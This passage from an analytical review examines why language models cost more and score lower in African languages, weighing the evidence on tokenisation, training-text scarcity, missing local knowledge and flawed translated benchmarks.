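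Neither study concentrated on Africa, and both predate o200k. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured 20 African languages with 11 tokenisers, using FLORES-200 sentences for 19 of the languages, and divided each language's tokens per word by the English figure. Somide treats this ratio as the extra price of expressing the same meaning, but languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. If *nitakupigia* splits into five tokens and its English translation, "I will call you", into four, the Swahili takes 1.25 times as many tokens in total but five times as many per word.

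The 2023 counts make it possible to correct Somide's per-word ratios for differences in word count between languages. With cl100k, Zulu has a token ratio of 2.20 in Petrov and colleagues' study and a per-word ratio of 2.90 in Somide's. The Zulu sentences must therefore have about 2.20/2.90, or 76%, as many words as the English ones. Multiplying Somide's per-word ratio for any other tokeniser by 0.76 gives an estimate of the token ratio for Zulu. The table gives estimates calculated this way for seven languages.

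| Language | Per-word ratio, o200k (Somide) | Words relative to English | Token ratio, cl100k (Petrov and colleagues) | Token ratio, o200k (estimate) | Token ratio, Gemma 4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.95 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 1.16 | 2.96 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
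| Zulu | 2.26 | 0.76 | 2.20 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| Amharic | 7.37 | 0.79 | 7.68 | 5.85 | 1.96 |

A direct count supports the estimates. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured a token ratio of 1.36 for French with o200k on a set of translated news articles, matching the estimate. For Wolof, the measured ratio was 1.62 and the estimate was 1.72, so the estimates could be off by several per cent.

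By Somide's measure, Hausa is the cheapest African language with o200k, and Zulu costs far more than Yoruba. After the correction, which compares the same text across languages, Swahili is cheaper than Hausa and Zulu is cheaper than Yoruba.

Amharic has gained most from newer tokenisers. Its per-word ratio fell from 9.68 with cl100k to 7.37 with o200k, and is 2.47 with the tokeniser of Google's open model Gemma 4. It also fell from 9.67 in Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.05 in Llama 4. Somide recommends Gemma 4 as the best single choice for a mix of African languages, but bases this on an average that Amharic, Tigrinya and N'Ko dominate. For the Latin-script languages in the table, o200k needs fewer tokens than Gemma 4.

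A large vocabulary helps a script only if the developers' training text includes enough of that script. Ten of Somide's 11 tokenisers have a per-word ratio between 8.6 and 8.9 for N'Ko, whether their vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or 262,000. The exception is Qwen 3, which has a ratio of 5.96 with a vocabulary of only about 152,000 tokens.

The ratio also depends on the kind of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba with o200k on 120 pieces of programming help, even though error names and code stayed in English. This figure is less reliable than the FLORES-200 ones because the Yoruba was machine-translated and the researchers checked it only for obvious faults.

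### The bill for one text

For models that use o200k, Somide used June 2026 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The next table applies these prices to a 1,000-word English text and its translations, each with a reply of the same length in the same language. The last column shows how much text fits in a 128,000-token context window, measured in words of equivalent English text.

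| Language | Tokens in the text | Reading 1,000 such texts | Writing 1,000 replies | Total | Text that fits in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,218 | $3.05 | $12.18 | $15.23 | 105,100 words |
| Swahili | 1,805 | $4.51 | $18.05 | $22.56 | 70,900 words |
| Amharic | 7,120 | $17.80 | $71.20 | $89.00 | 18,000 words |

Somide's figures for Amharic are higher because Somide prices 1,000 words of each language, although a 1,000-word English text takes only about 790 words in Amharic. For a service with a million exchanges a month, Somide estimates a yearly bill of $1.35 million in Amharic and $183,000 in English. The Amharic bill would be about $1.07 million for the same content as the English.

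The price difference is smaller for most chatbots, because developers often write the standing instructions in English and send them with every request. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, and the question and reply would each take 50 tokens in English. A thousand requests then cost $3.13 in English and $6.15 in Amharic, about twice as much instead of nearly six times. Many providers also discount repeated input, by 50 to 90% according to Somide. With a 90% discount on the instructions, the bills fall to $0.88 and $3.90, but Amharic then costs about four and a half times as much as English.

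Exchange rates affect price separately from token counts. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the naira fell from about 900 to 1,360 to the dollar, which raised the naira price of any API that charges in dollars by 51%. A Nigerian company pays this increase on English requests too, although Somide multiplies currency losses by the token ratio to get a combined burden.

Extra tokens also slow down replies, because a model generates one token at a time. At the same speed per token, an Amharic reply would take nearly six times as long as an English one. Extra input adds less delay. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, Shan took almost twice as long as English, even though it had about 19 times as many tokens. None of these studies timed a commercial API in an African language.

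### How much fits in the context window

By Somide's count, 128,000 tokens of Amharic hold as much content as about 17,400 tokens of English. The corrected ratio gives about 21,900. Somide describes 17,400 tokens as less than GPT-3.5's original context window, but that window was only 4,096 tokens.

In 2023 such a small window seriously limited what people could do in Amharic. Ahia and colleagues found that most of the Amharic articles in their summarisation test left no room to give ChatGPT even one worked example. English articles did leave room, and examples improved the results in most languages. Today's windows remove that problem for short tasks, but not for a service that has to take in a long contract, a large set of farming manuals or months of conversation.

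Long inputs can also cost more per token. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that. Serval calculated that a French prompt costs 2.8 times as much as its English equivalent when only the French one is over the limit. If Gemini splits Swahili into tokens the way Gemma 4 does, the figure for Swahili would be about 3.3.

### Which tokenisers outsiders can measure

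OpenAI publishes its o200k tokeniser, so anyone can count tokens on their own computer and see how it splits a text. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish theirs too. Google and Anthropic don't publish the tokenisers of their latest commercial models, but both offer a service that counts the tokens in a text.

| Company | What outsiders can use | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published tokeniser for GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 20 African languages |
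| Google | Counting service, and the published tokeniser of Gemma | 20 African languages with Gemma 4, none with Gemini |
| Anthropic | Counting service only | French and Chinese |
| Mistral | Published tokeniser | 20 African languages |
| DeepSeek | Published tokeniser | 20 African languages |

Gemma is a reasonable stand-in for Gemini. Serval reports that Gemma 3 uses the same tokeniser as Gemini 2.0, but newer Gemini models may use a different one.

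For Claude, Serval sent thousands of sentences to Anthropic's free counting service and subtracted the seven tokens that each message adds. French needed 1.45 times as many tokens as English, similar to the ratio for other companies' models. But the tokeniser of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 split the English text into 84,000 tokens, compared with about 52,000 for OpenAI's o200k. At the same price per token, Claude would therefore cost about 60% more than an OpenAI model for the same English text, so comparing prices per million tokens is misleading without also comparing token counts.

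A developer who uses Claude can measure how much more Yoruba costs than English by sending the same few hundred sentences in both languages to Anthropic's token-counting service. Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, but they are precise enough to show whether Yoruba costs 1.5 or seven times as much, which Somide argues a developer can't know.

### Whether more tokens make answers worse

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared token counts with accuracy on the knowledge questions of *IrokoBench* in 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five school subjects, they fitted a straight line:

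accuracy = a + b × (tokens per word)

The slope b was negative in all 50 cases, meaning that languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower scores. The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word went with a score 18.5 points lower. Before correction for multiple tests, 24 of the 50 slopes were significant at the 5% level, though two or three would reach that level by chance even if there were no link. Twelve remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives.

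All 12 belong to open-weight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro account for 15 of the 50 slopes, and two of those 15 were significant before the correction and none after it. The 50 slopes are also not independent, because they come from the same questions in the same languages. If Ewe has many tokens per word and little training text, it will pull down all 50 lines.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the abstract of another version of *The Token Tax*, for a March 2026 workshop, where they write that tokens per word "reliably predicts accuracy". Both versions have the same regression table, which supports only the more cautious wording.

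The table also suggests that each line has 17 data points, although the paper describes 16 African languages. For a correlation r over n points, the test statistic is

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For Llama on microeconomics, r is −0.690 and t is −3.691, which implies 17 data points. The other rows checked imply the same number. The extra point is probably English or French, which have high scores and few tokens per word. Adding either would make every fitted line slope downward, even if token counts made no difference among African languages.

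A link between token counts and accuracy would not prove that high token counts lower accuracy. Developers build both the vocabulary and the model from large collections of text, so a language with little text tends to get more tokens per word and a model that handles it less well. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of token counts from that of scarce text. In Robinson and colleagues' 2023 translation test, the number of Wikipedia pages in a language predicted ChatGPT's shortfall much better than the number of tokens per sentence did.

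Somide ran a similar comparison for GPT-4o with 15 African languages and no English. The correlation between the per-word ratio and average accuracy was 0.04, or −0.12 using ranks. This is weak evidence of no effect, because with 15 languages only a correlation beyond about ±0.51 would be significant. The averages also include the Lingala inference score, which probably reflects a faulty test file.

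Comparing individual languages is more informative. GPT-4o averaged 37.0 in Wolof, which has a per-word ratio of only 1.52, and 59.3 in Amharic, which has a ratio of 7.37. Its Amharic score on natural language inference was 71.8, one of its best on that task, so a high token count evidently doesn't prevent a model from classifying Amharic text well. Lundin and colleagues' line for GPT-4o's microeconomics scores starts at 94.2 and falls by 15.0 points for each token per word. At Somide's count of nine tokens per Amharic word, the line would predict a score of about −40.

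Lundin and colleagues describe Amharic as intermediate in tokens per word and place Swahili above Zulu. Somide found Amharic far above both, and Zulu above Swahili with every tokeniser, so the two studies must have counted differently.

Comparing models that share a tokeniser is a better test, because the token counts stay the same while the model changes. In Lundin and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's V3 averaged 54.0 in the African languages, while R1, which uses the same tokeniser but reasons at length before answering, averaged 67.1. The gap with English fell from 34.4 points to 22.9. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 translated into Amharic much better than GPT-4o did, even though Serval lists both generations as using the o200k tokeniser. The shortfall in African languages can therefore shrink considerably without any change in how the text is split. These comparisons can't show how much better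 the models would do with fewer tokens.

Somide concludes that developers can choose a tokeniser to save money without worrying about quality, but the comparison covered only GPT-4o. Developers can't change an API's tokeniser without changing the model, which could also change the quality. For example, Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as GPT-4o for Amharic, but it could write worse Amharic.

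### Whether twice the tokens means four times the training cost

Both versions of *The Token Tax* state that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, because the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens. By this logic, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B would cost $420 million instead of $105 million if the text took twice as many tokens.

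This confuses the size of the whole training collection with the length of each piece that the model processes. Developers cut the collection into sequences of limited length, and attention compares tokens only within a sequence. If the collection has T tokens and each sequence has n, there are T/n sequences. Let the cost of one sequence be a × n for the work that grows in line with length, plus b × n² for attention. The total is then

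(T/n) × (a × n + b × n²) = T × (a + b × n)

If sequence length stays the same, doubling the total token count T doubles the cost from $105 million to $210 million. The cost could rise further if developers also doubled the sequence length n to keep the same amount of content in each sequence. If attention made up 20% of the original cost, the total would then be 2.4 times as high. It would be four times as high only if attention made up all of the original cost.

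The calculation also assumes that all the training text is in the language with more tokens. If that language made up 1% of the text, doubling its tokens would add about 1% to the cost, or roughly $1 million.

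## Studies of why scores fall

Researchers usually blame low scores in African languages on a shortage of training text. They are probably right, but much of the evidence is correlational and can't rule out other causes. A few newer studies change one thing at a time, such as the country a question is about or the text a model trains on. Their results support the usual explanation and add a second one, that models lack many facts about Africa in any language.

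### Web text and scores

Azime and colleagues count over four billion non-English documents in FineWeb2. Russian accounts for 13.3% of them, French for about 7%, and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. On Wikipedia, 53 African languages together have less than 5% of the articles, while German alone has 4.6%.

Models tend to score higher in languages with more web text. In the AfroBench results, Swahili (2.4 gigabytes of web text) is usually near the top and Wolof (5 megabytes) near the bottom. Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's score, relative to English, with the amount of FineWeb2 text for each of the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite. The rank correlation was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. They advise caution because the number of languages is small.

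A standard approximation shows how much caution. For a rank correlation r over n languages, it converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1.03/√(n − 3). With 14 languages, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.95 for topic classification and from about 0.15 to 0.88 for translation. Some link almost certainly exists in both tasks, but for translation it could be weak or very strong.

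Adding more languages would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show what causes the link. Languages with a lot of web text also tend to have more speakers, more schooling and more experienced translators to prepare the tests, and any of these could raise scores. With so few languages, it is easy to find a separate reason for each exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well at topic classification in Amharic but much worse at translation, which Azime and colleagues attribute to how models split Amharic script into tokens. It translated into Yoruba about as badly as into Wolof, which they attribute to errors in FLORES-200. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither can be tested with these 14 data points.

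### Language policy

Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, attribute the shortage of text in African languages to government policy. In Nigeria, English is the official language and only three of 512 Indigenous languages have regional recognition. In Tanzania, Swahili is the only one of 118 Indigenous languages with official status. Governments that work in English, French or Portuguese publish in those languages, and schools and newspapers mostly do the same. Speakers of other languages then write less in them online, researchers build fewer datasets, and models perform worse.

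To support this argument, Adebara and colleagues assembled Sahara, a benchmark of 30 public datasets covering 517 African languages. Only 45 of the languages have more than one dataset. The rest have only labelled sentences for language identification. Amharic has the most datasets (11), followed by Yoruba (10) and Hausa (9). Most of the 45 have official status or are spoken by a large share of their country's population.

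The Sahara paper's abstract states that policy-driven differences in data "directly impact" how well models work, but the analysis only shows that official languages have more datasets. Languages with more speakers are more likely to gain official status and to attract researchers, so size alone could produce the same pattern. A better test would compare languages with similar numbers of speakers but different legal status. Sahara also counts labelled datasets, whereas companies train mostly on other text. Policy is a plausible explanation for why some languages have more text than others, but so far the argument is historical and has little statistical support.

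### The same questions about three countries

A model can fail a question in Yoruba because it reads Yoruba badly or because it doesn't know the answer in any language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish these causes. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Most ask for official figures, such as the fertility rate. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, so every model answered 1,500 questions across the five languages.

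The researchers tested six large models and two small open ones adapted to Nigerian languages. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
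| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the UK and US. Scores fell 9 points on Nigeria and 22 to 24 points on the UK and US when the language changed from English to Yoruba. Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the four Nigerian languages, but scores fell least in it, probably because it is close to English.

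Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than three times as much as language, because it lowers scores by 30 points and language lowers them by 9. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the 30-point drop starts from a score of 50 and the 9-point drop starts from a score of 20. Compared with English questions about the US, scores are 30 points lower on English questions about Nigeria and 24 points lower on Yoruba questions about the US. Missing knowledge is still the larger problem, but by much less.

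The pattern is simpler in proportions. In Yoruba the models kept 56% of their English score on Nigeria, 56% on the UK and 53% on the US. In Hausa they kept 75%, 72% and 70%. A rough model of the whole table is therefore

score = share of facts known in English × share of those that survive in the other language

The estimate for Yoruba questions about Nigeria is 20.1 × 0.53, or about 10.7, using the US figure for the share retained. The actual score was 11.2.

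These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows scores on the Nigerian questions for five of them.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

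Each score rests on 100 questions, so chance can move it by about nine points either way, and GPT-5.6's higher score in Igbo than in English could be due to chance. The UK and US questions show the effect of language more clearly because the models know more of the answers. When these questions were asked in the four Nigerian languages instead of English, GPT-5.6's and Claude Opus 5's average scores changed by between −6 and +3 points, while Qwen3's and Mistral Large 3's fell by about 30. The two strongest models therefore lose little accuracy when a short factual question is in Hausa or Yoruba, but far more when it is about Nigeria instead of the UK or US. The three best models scored between 66 and 79 on the UK and US questions in English, and no more than 29 on the Nigerian ones.

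Afolabi and colleagues also asked the Nigerian questions in each local language but requested answers in English. The average score rose by 1.9 points in Yoruba and 0.5 in Pidgin, and fell by less than a point in Hausa and Igbo, so difficulty writing in these languages doesn't explain the low scores. A model that misreads a Yoruba question will answer it wrongly in any language, so the results don't support the researchers' further claim that a model that fails a question in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. All eight models gave the correct age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 survey when the question was in English, but only four did when it was in Yoruba.

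Three features of the test may exaggerate the knowledge effect or limit what it shows:

- Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one document, the report of the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. The models averaged 8.6% on those and 59.8% on 11 questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation means.
- Some British and American answers are easy to guess. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones concern water and sanitation. A model can guess that almost every British household has safe water, but not the exact Nigerian percentage. These questions alone could account for eight or nine of the 30 points.
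- Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no person checked the grades.

The researchers argue that recency alone doesn't explain why the Nigerian figures are missing, since models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%). This evidence is weak because only three questions concern that census.

Their own explanation is that the figures are public but sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on running prose. An English-only test of Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries fits this explanation. The model correctly answered 97.7% of questions about politics and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about statistics. Its overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. If the explanation is right, a developer building a health service could improve answers in every language by giving the model the relevant tables with each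 question. Afolabi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

### Cultural questions

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that language is the bigger problem. Native speakers in 12 countries collected photographs of local subjects such as food, places and objects. They wrote roughly 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 15 languages, with English versions. The researchers compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on the inference and knowledge questions in *IrokoBench*. They tested one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several open ones. The table gives results for three models, with the gaps from English in points.

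| Model | Inference gap | Knowledge gap | Cultural questions in English | Cultural questions in African languages | Cultural gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 10.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 46.8 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 31.3 | 18.5 |

Tonja and colleagues treat the inference gaps (13 to 47 points) as a measure of language understanding and the cultural gaps (2 to 19 points) as a measure of cultural knowledge. Because the inference range is higher, they call language the dominant limitation.

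The argument is flawed because every gap in the table compares English with African languages on the same questions, so each gap measures the effect of language. Missing cultural knowledge would lower the English scores, and those scores are low. Gemini answered 78.7% of the cultural questions correctly in English when it could choose from four options, and 38% when it had to write the answer itself. On the multiple-choice questions, it lost more than 21 points in English and only 2.4 more when the questions were in African languages. Gemini may have lost some of those 21 points by misreading the photographs, but the result looks much more like the one from Nigeria than the paper's conclusion suggests.

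The conclusion fits the small open models better. Qwen's margin over guessing falls from about 25 points in English, where it scores 49.8, to about six in African languages, where it scores 31.3.

Even so, both papers could be right about their own questions. Suppose that a model loses half of what it knows whenever a question is in Yoruba:

| Type of question | Facts known in English, out of 100 | Answered in Yoruba | Lost to missing knowledge | Lost to language |
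|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday culture | 90 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Official statistics | 20 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

The model is equally bad at reading Yoruba in both rows, but language looks like the main problem for cultural questions and missing knowledge for statistical ones. Afolabi and colleagues similarly explain the disagreement by pointing out that people write about everyday culture all over the web, so models have mostly learned it, while few people write out survey tables in prose.

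Bilingual speakers rated the models' answers to 50 open-ended questions in each of eight languages, and Gemini did better in the African languages than in English. One possible reason is that the name of a local dish or garment comes from the local language, so a question in that language already contains some of the right vocabulary.

### Translating the questions into English

If a model fails only because it reads a language badly, translating the question into English first should help. Adelani and colleagues tested this by translating the *IrokoBench* questions with NLLB. The table gives average scores across the three tasks, taken from the paper's first version (June 2024). GPT-4o scored lower here than its August 2024 version did in later tests.

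| Model | In African languages | Machine-translated into English | Original English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.2 | 37.0 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.3 | 45.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.9 | 41.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 48.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (open) | 25.5 | 44.5 | 70.7 |

Translation helped the models that were weakest in African languages. Llama 3 70B gained 19 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly 11. GPT-4o gained nothing and GPT-4 Turbo lost about four points, presumably because they already handled text in most of these languages about as well as NLLB could translate it.

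All five models still scored far below their results on the original English questions. GPT-4o was 24 points short, even though both sets were in English. A perfect translation would by definition close the gap, so NLLB must have lost or distorted a good deal. The translate-test therefore doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from the language, because it replaces the model's reading errors with the translator's.

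The mathematics scores also look suspect. On the same machine-translated problems, Llama 3 70B scored 45.3 and GPT-4o only 32.4, although GPT-4o was the stronger model on most other tests in the paper. The scoring program may have failed to recognise some of GPT-4o's answers. Without the mathematics scores, translation lowers GPT-4o's average slightly, because its inference score falls from 62.7 to 59.9 while its knowledge score stays at 52.3.

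### Adding data

The best way to find out whether a shortage of training text causes low scores is to train the model on more text and test it again. Outside researchers can't retrain GPT or Claude, so they use open models.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B more than 400 times on small sets of translated questions. On average, a model gained 5.6 points in the language of its training questions and 2.9 points in other African languages. Gains also depended heavily on the subject of the training questions. Models trained on college medicine questions gained 17.4 points on clinical knowledge, while those trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, gained only 1.2 points on clinical knowledge.

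The training sets were tiny. In one experiment, doubling the number of medical questions from 33 to 66 added 2.3 points. Using the questions that GPT-4o rated most useful for training, rather than least useful, added 5.4. Because 66 questions are too few to teach a model Tsonga, the training more likely taught Llama to handle questions of this form and to use medical knowledge it already had, since it scored 82.3 on clinical knowledge in English but averaged 40.6 in the African languages. Even with the gain from fine-tuning, Llama would reach only about 58, well below the 70.6 that GPT-4o scored without it.

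Continued pre-training adds far more text. *AfriqueLLM* trained open models further on about 26 billion tokens, mostly web text in 20 African languages, with smaller amounts of computer code, mathematics and documents that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. Qwen 3 14B's average score over seven tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.6, above the 60.7 of Gemma 3 27B, a model about twice its size. Qwen's average English score fell from 83.4 to 79.9.

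One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of text. They first trained Qwen 3.5 4B on the 20 languages, then made a second version with more code and mathematics, and a third that also had text in 30 more African languages. Standard tests exist for five of the added languages: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. The original model averaged 32.3 in these five. The first two versions, which had no text in them, scored 32.0, and the third scored 48.6. In the original 20 languages, the second and third versions both scored 58.3. Scores in the five added languages rose only when the training data included text in them.

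The gains were very uneven across tasks:

| Task in the five added languages | Without their text | With their text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (SSA-COMET) | 24.1 | 56.3 | +32.3 |
| Intent classification | 32.4 | 61.4 | +29.0 |
| Topic classification | 56.0 | 75.8 | +19.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 36.8 | 51.6 | +14.8 |
| Mathematics | 8.1 | 21.1 | +12.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 32.7 | 37.7 | +4.9 |
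| Natural language inference | 33.7 | 36.3 | +2.6 |

Training on text in a language taught the model to translate and label sentences in that language but did little to improve its answers to knowledge questions. On natural language inference, it stayed close to the 33.3 expected from guessing. The type of text also matters. When Gemma 3 12B trained on web text alone, its scores in African languages fell from 24.1 to 23.8 in mathematics and from 48.2 to 46.7 in knowledge. When the training text also included code, mathematics and the translated documents, the scores were 30.9 in mathematics and 48.5 in knowledge.

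Gains were also largest in the languages a model knew least. Gemma 3 12B gained 13.1 points in Oromo and lost 0.5 in Swahili, which it already handled well. Companies whose models have already trained on most of the available Swahili should therefore expect little improvement from adding similar data. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how much a larger commercial model would gain from extra Wolof data.

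Training a model on more data in a language doesn't necessarily teach it facts about the places where people speak that language. N-ATLaS, one of the two small models in the Nigerian test, had trained on about 200,000 instructions in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. On the Nigerian questions, it scored 12 in Hausa, 6 in Igbo, 8 in Yoruba and 15 in English.

### Confidence and difficulty

Many services would be safer if the model passed questions to a person when its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested whether this holds in 16 African languages and English, mainly on the knowledge questions of *IrokoBench*. All the models were open, and the main results come from seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

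Grimbly used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When confidence was measured as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, the average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

This could mean that models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages. It could also reflect the difficulty of the questions, because models are also worse at judging their answers to hard questions in English, and almost every question is harder for them in an African language. Grimbly adjusted for difficulty in two ways and got very different results.

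One analysis dropped the easier English questions until the models' accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages. The difference in AUROC between English and the African languages then almost vanished, because the models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on the remaining English questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54.

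Another comparison used questions that are equally difficult in English, as judged by how often other models get them wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the difference remained, depending on the method. But the models still answered these questions less accurately in the African languages, so the questions were not equally hard in both. Grimbly concludes that the data can't separate the effect of weaker confidence from the effect of questions being harder for the model. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy by nine points in the eight models below 32 billion parameters, and closed about a quarter of the difference that remained after matching questions on their difficulty in English.

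The practical effect is clearer than the cause. Grimbly calculated how many questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right in English and 35 in Igbo. If it were more confident in every right Igbo answer than in any wrong one, it could answer 50 of the questions, 35 right and 15 wrong, for the same 30% error rate. With perfect ranking like this, the seven models could have answered 51% of the questions in African languages, but with their actual confidence they could answer only 7.6%.

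Adjusting the confidence figures to match real accuracy didn't help, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Asking a model to state its confidence in words was worse still. In African languages, stated confidence was off by an average of 56 points, against 43 for the model's internal probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. A developer whose API returns only text would have to rely on stated confidence. Commercial models may do better, but Grimbly did not test any.

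### Faulty and unsuitable questions

Some of the gap comes from the tests. Translators make mistakes, and a sentence that is ordinary in English can be strange elsewhere. Alhanai and colleagues measured both problems in their Winogrande translations. A second translator corrected between 4.9% (Southern Sotho) and 65.3% (Shona) of the items. Two evaluators then rated the corrected versions, and at least one judged 5.3% completely wrong. They found about a fifth acceptable as translations but culturally odd. For example, one sentence in the original test requires the reader to link a dislike of the song "Sandstorm" with buying a ticket to a jazz concert.

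GPT-4o averaged 83.9 on this test in English and 64.8 in the African languages, a gap of 19.1 points. How much of that could faulty questions explain? If GPT-4o had to guess on the completely wrong translations, where each question has two options, its score would drop by

0.053 × (83.9 − 50) ≈ 1.8 points

GPT-4o also averaged 3.3 points higher on the natural sentences than on the odd ones. If a fifth of the sentences are odd, replacing them with natural ones would raise its average by about 0.7. Together the two effects account for about 2.5 of the 19 points. The real share is probably somewhat larger, because the evaluators accepted translations that were wrong but understandable, and those could still mislead a model.

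Other tests may be affected more, since a label that is correct in English can be wrong after translation. Adebara and colleagues give the example of English adjectives that become nouns or verbs in Yoruba, which has few adjectives. A translated test that still expects the answer "adjective" would mark a correct reply as wrong.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

The table lists the four main explanations, from the best supported to the least.

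| Cause | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text in the language | Adding text raised Qwen 3.5 4B's average by 16.6 points in five languages | Nobody outside the companies can repeat this on a commercial model |
| Missing facts about Africa | In English, models scored 30 points lower on Nigerian statistics than on British or American ones | One survey supplies most of the answers, and some foreign answers are easy to guess |
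| Harder or badly translated questions | Evaluators found wrong and odd translations in Winogrande | These explain only a few points there, and other tests lack similar checks |
| Too many tokens | Languages with more tokens per word tended to score lower | The link was not significant for any commercial model after correction |

The top two causes are close, and which matters more depends on the task and the model. Translation and text classification depend mostly on how well a model knows the language, and extra text improved both a great deal. Answering questions about local facts also depends on whether anyone has written those facts down in a form that models learn from. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, missing facts now seem to be the larger obstacle on short questions in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. These are among the African languages with the most text, so the same may not hold for Ewe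 or Wolof. No study in either of those languages has yet used the same questions about several countries.

Tokenisation comes last among the explanations for wrong answers, though it clearly affects price. Its effect on accuracy is also hard to separate from that of scarce training text. Continued pre-training normally leaves a model's tokeniser unchanged, so the large gains in the *AfriqueLLM* experiments probably came without any reduction in token counts.
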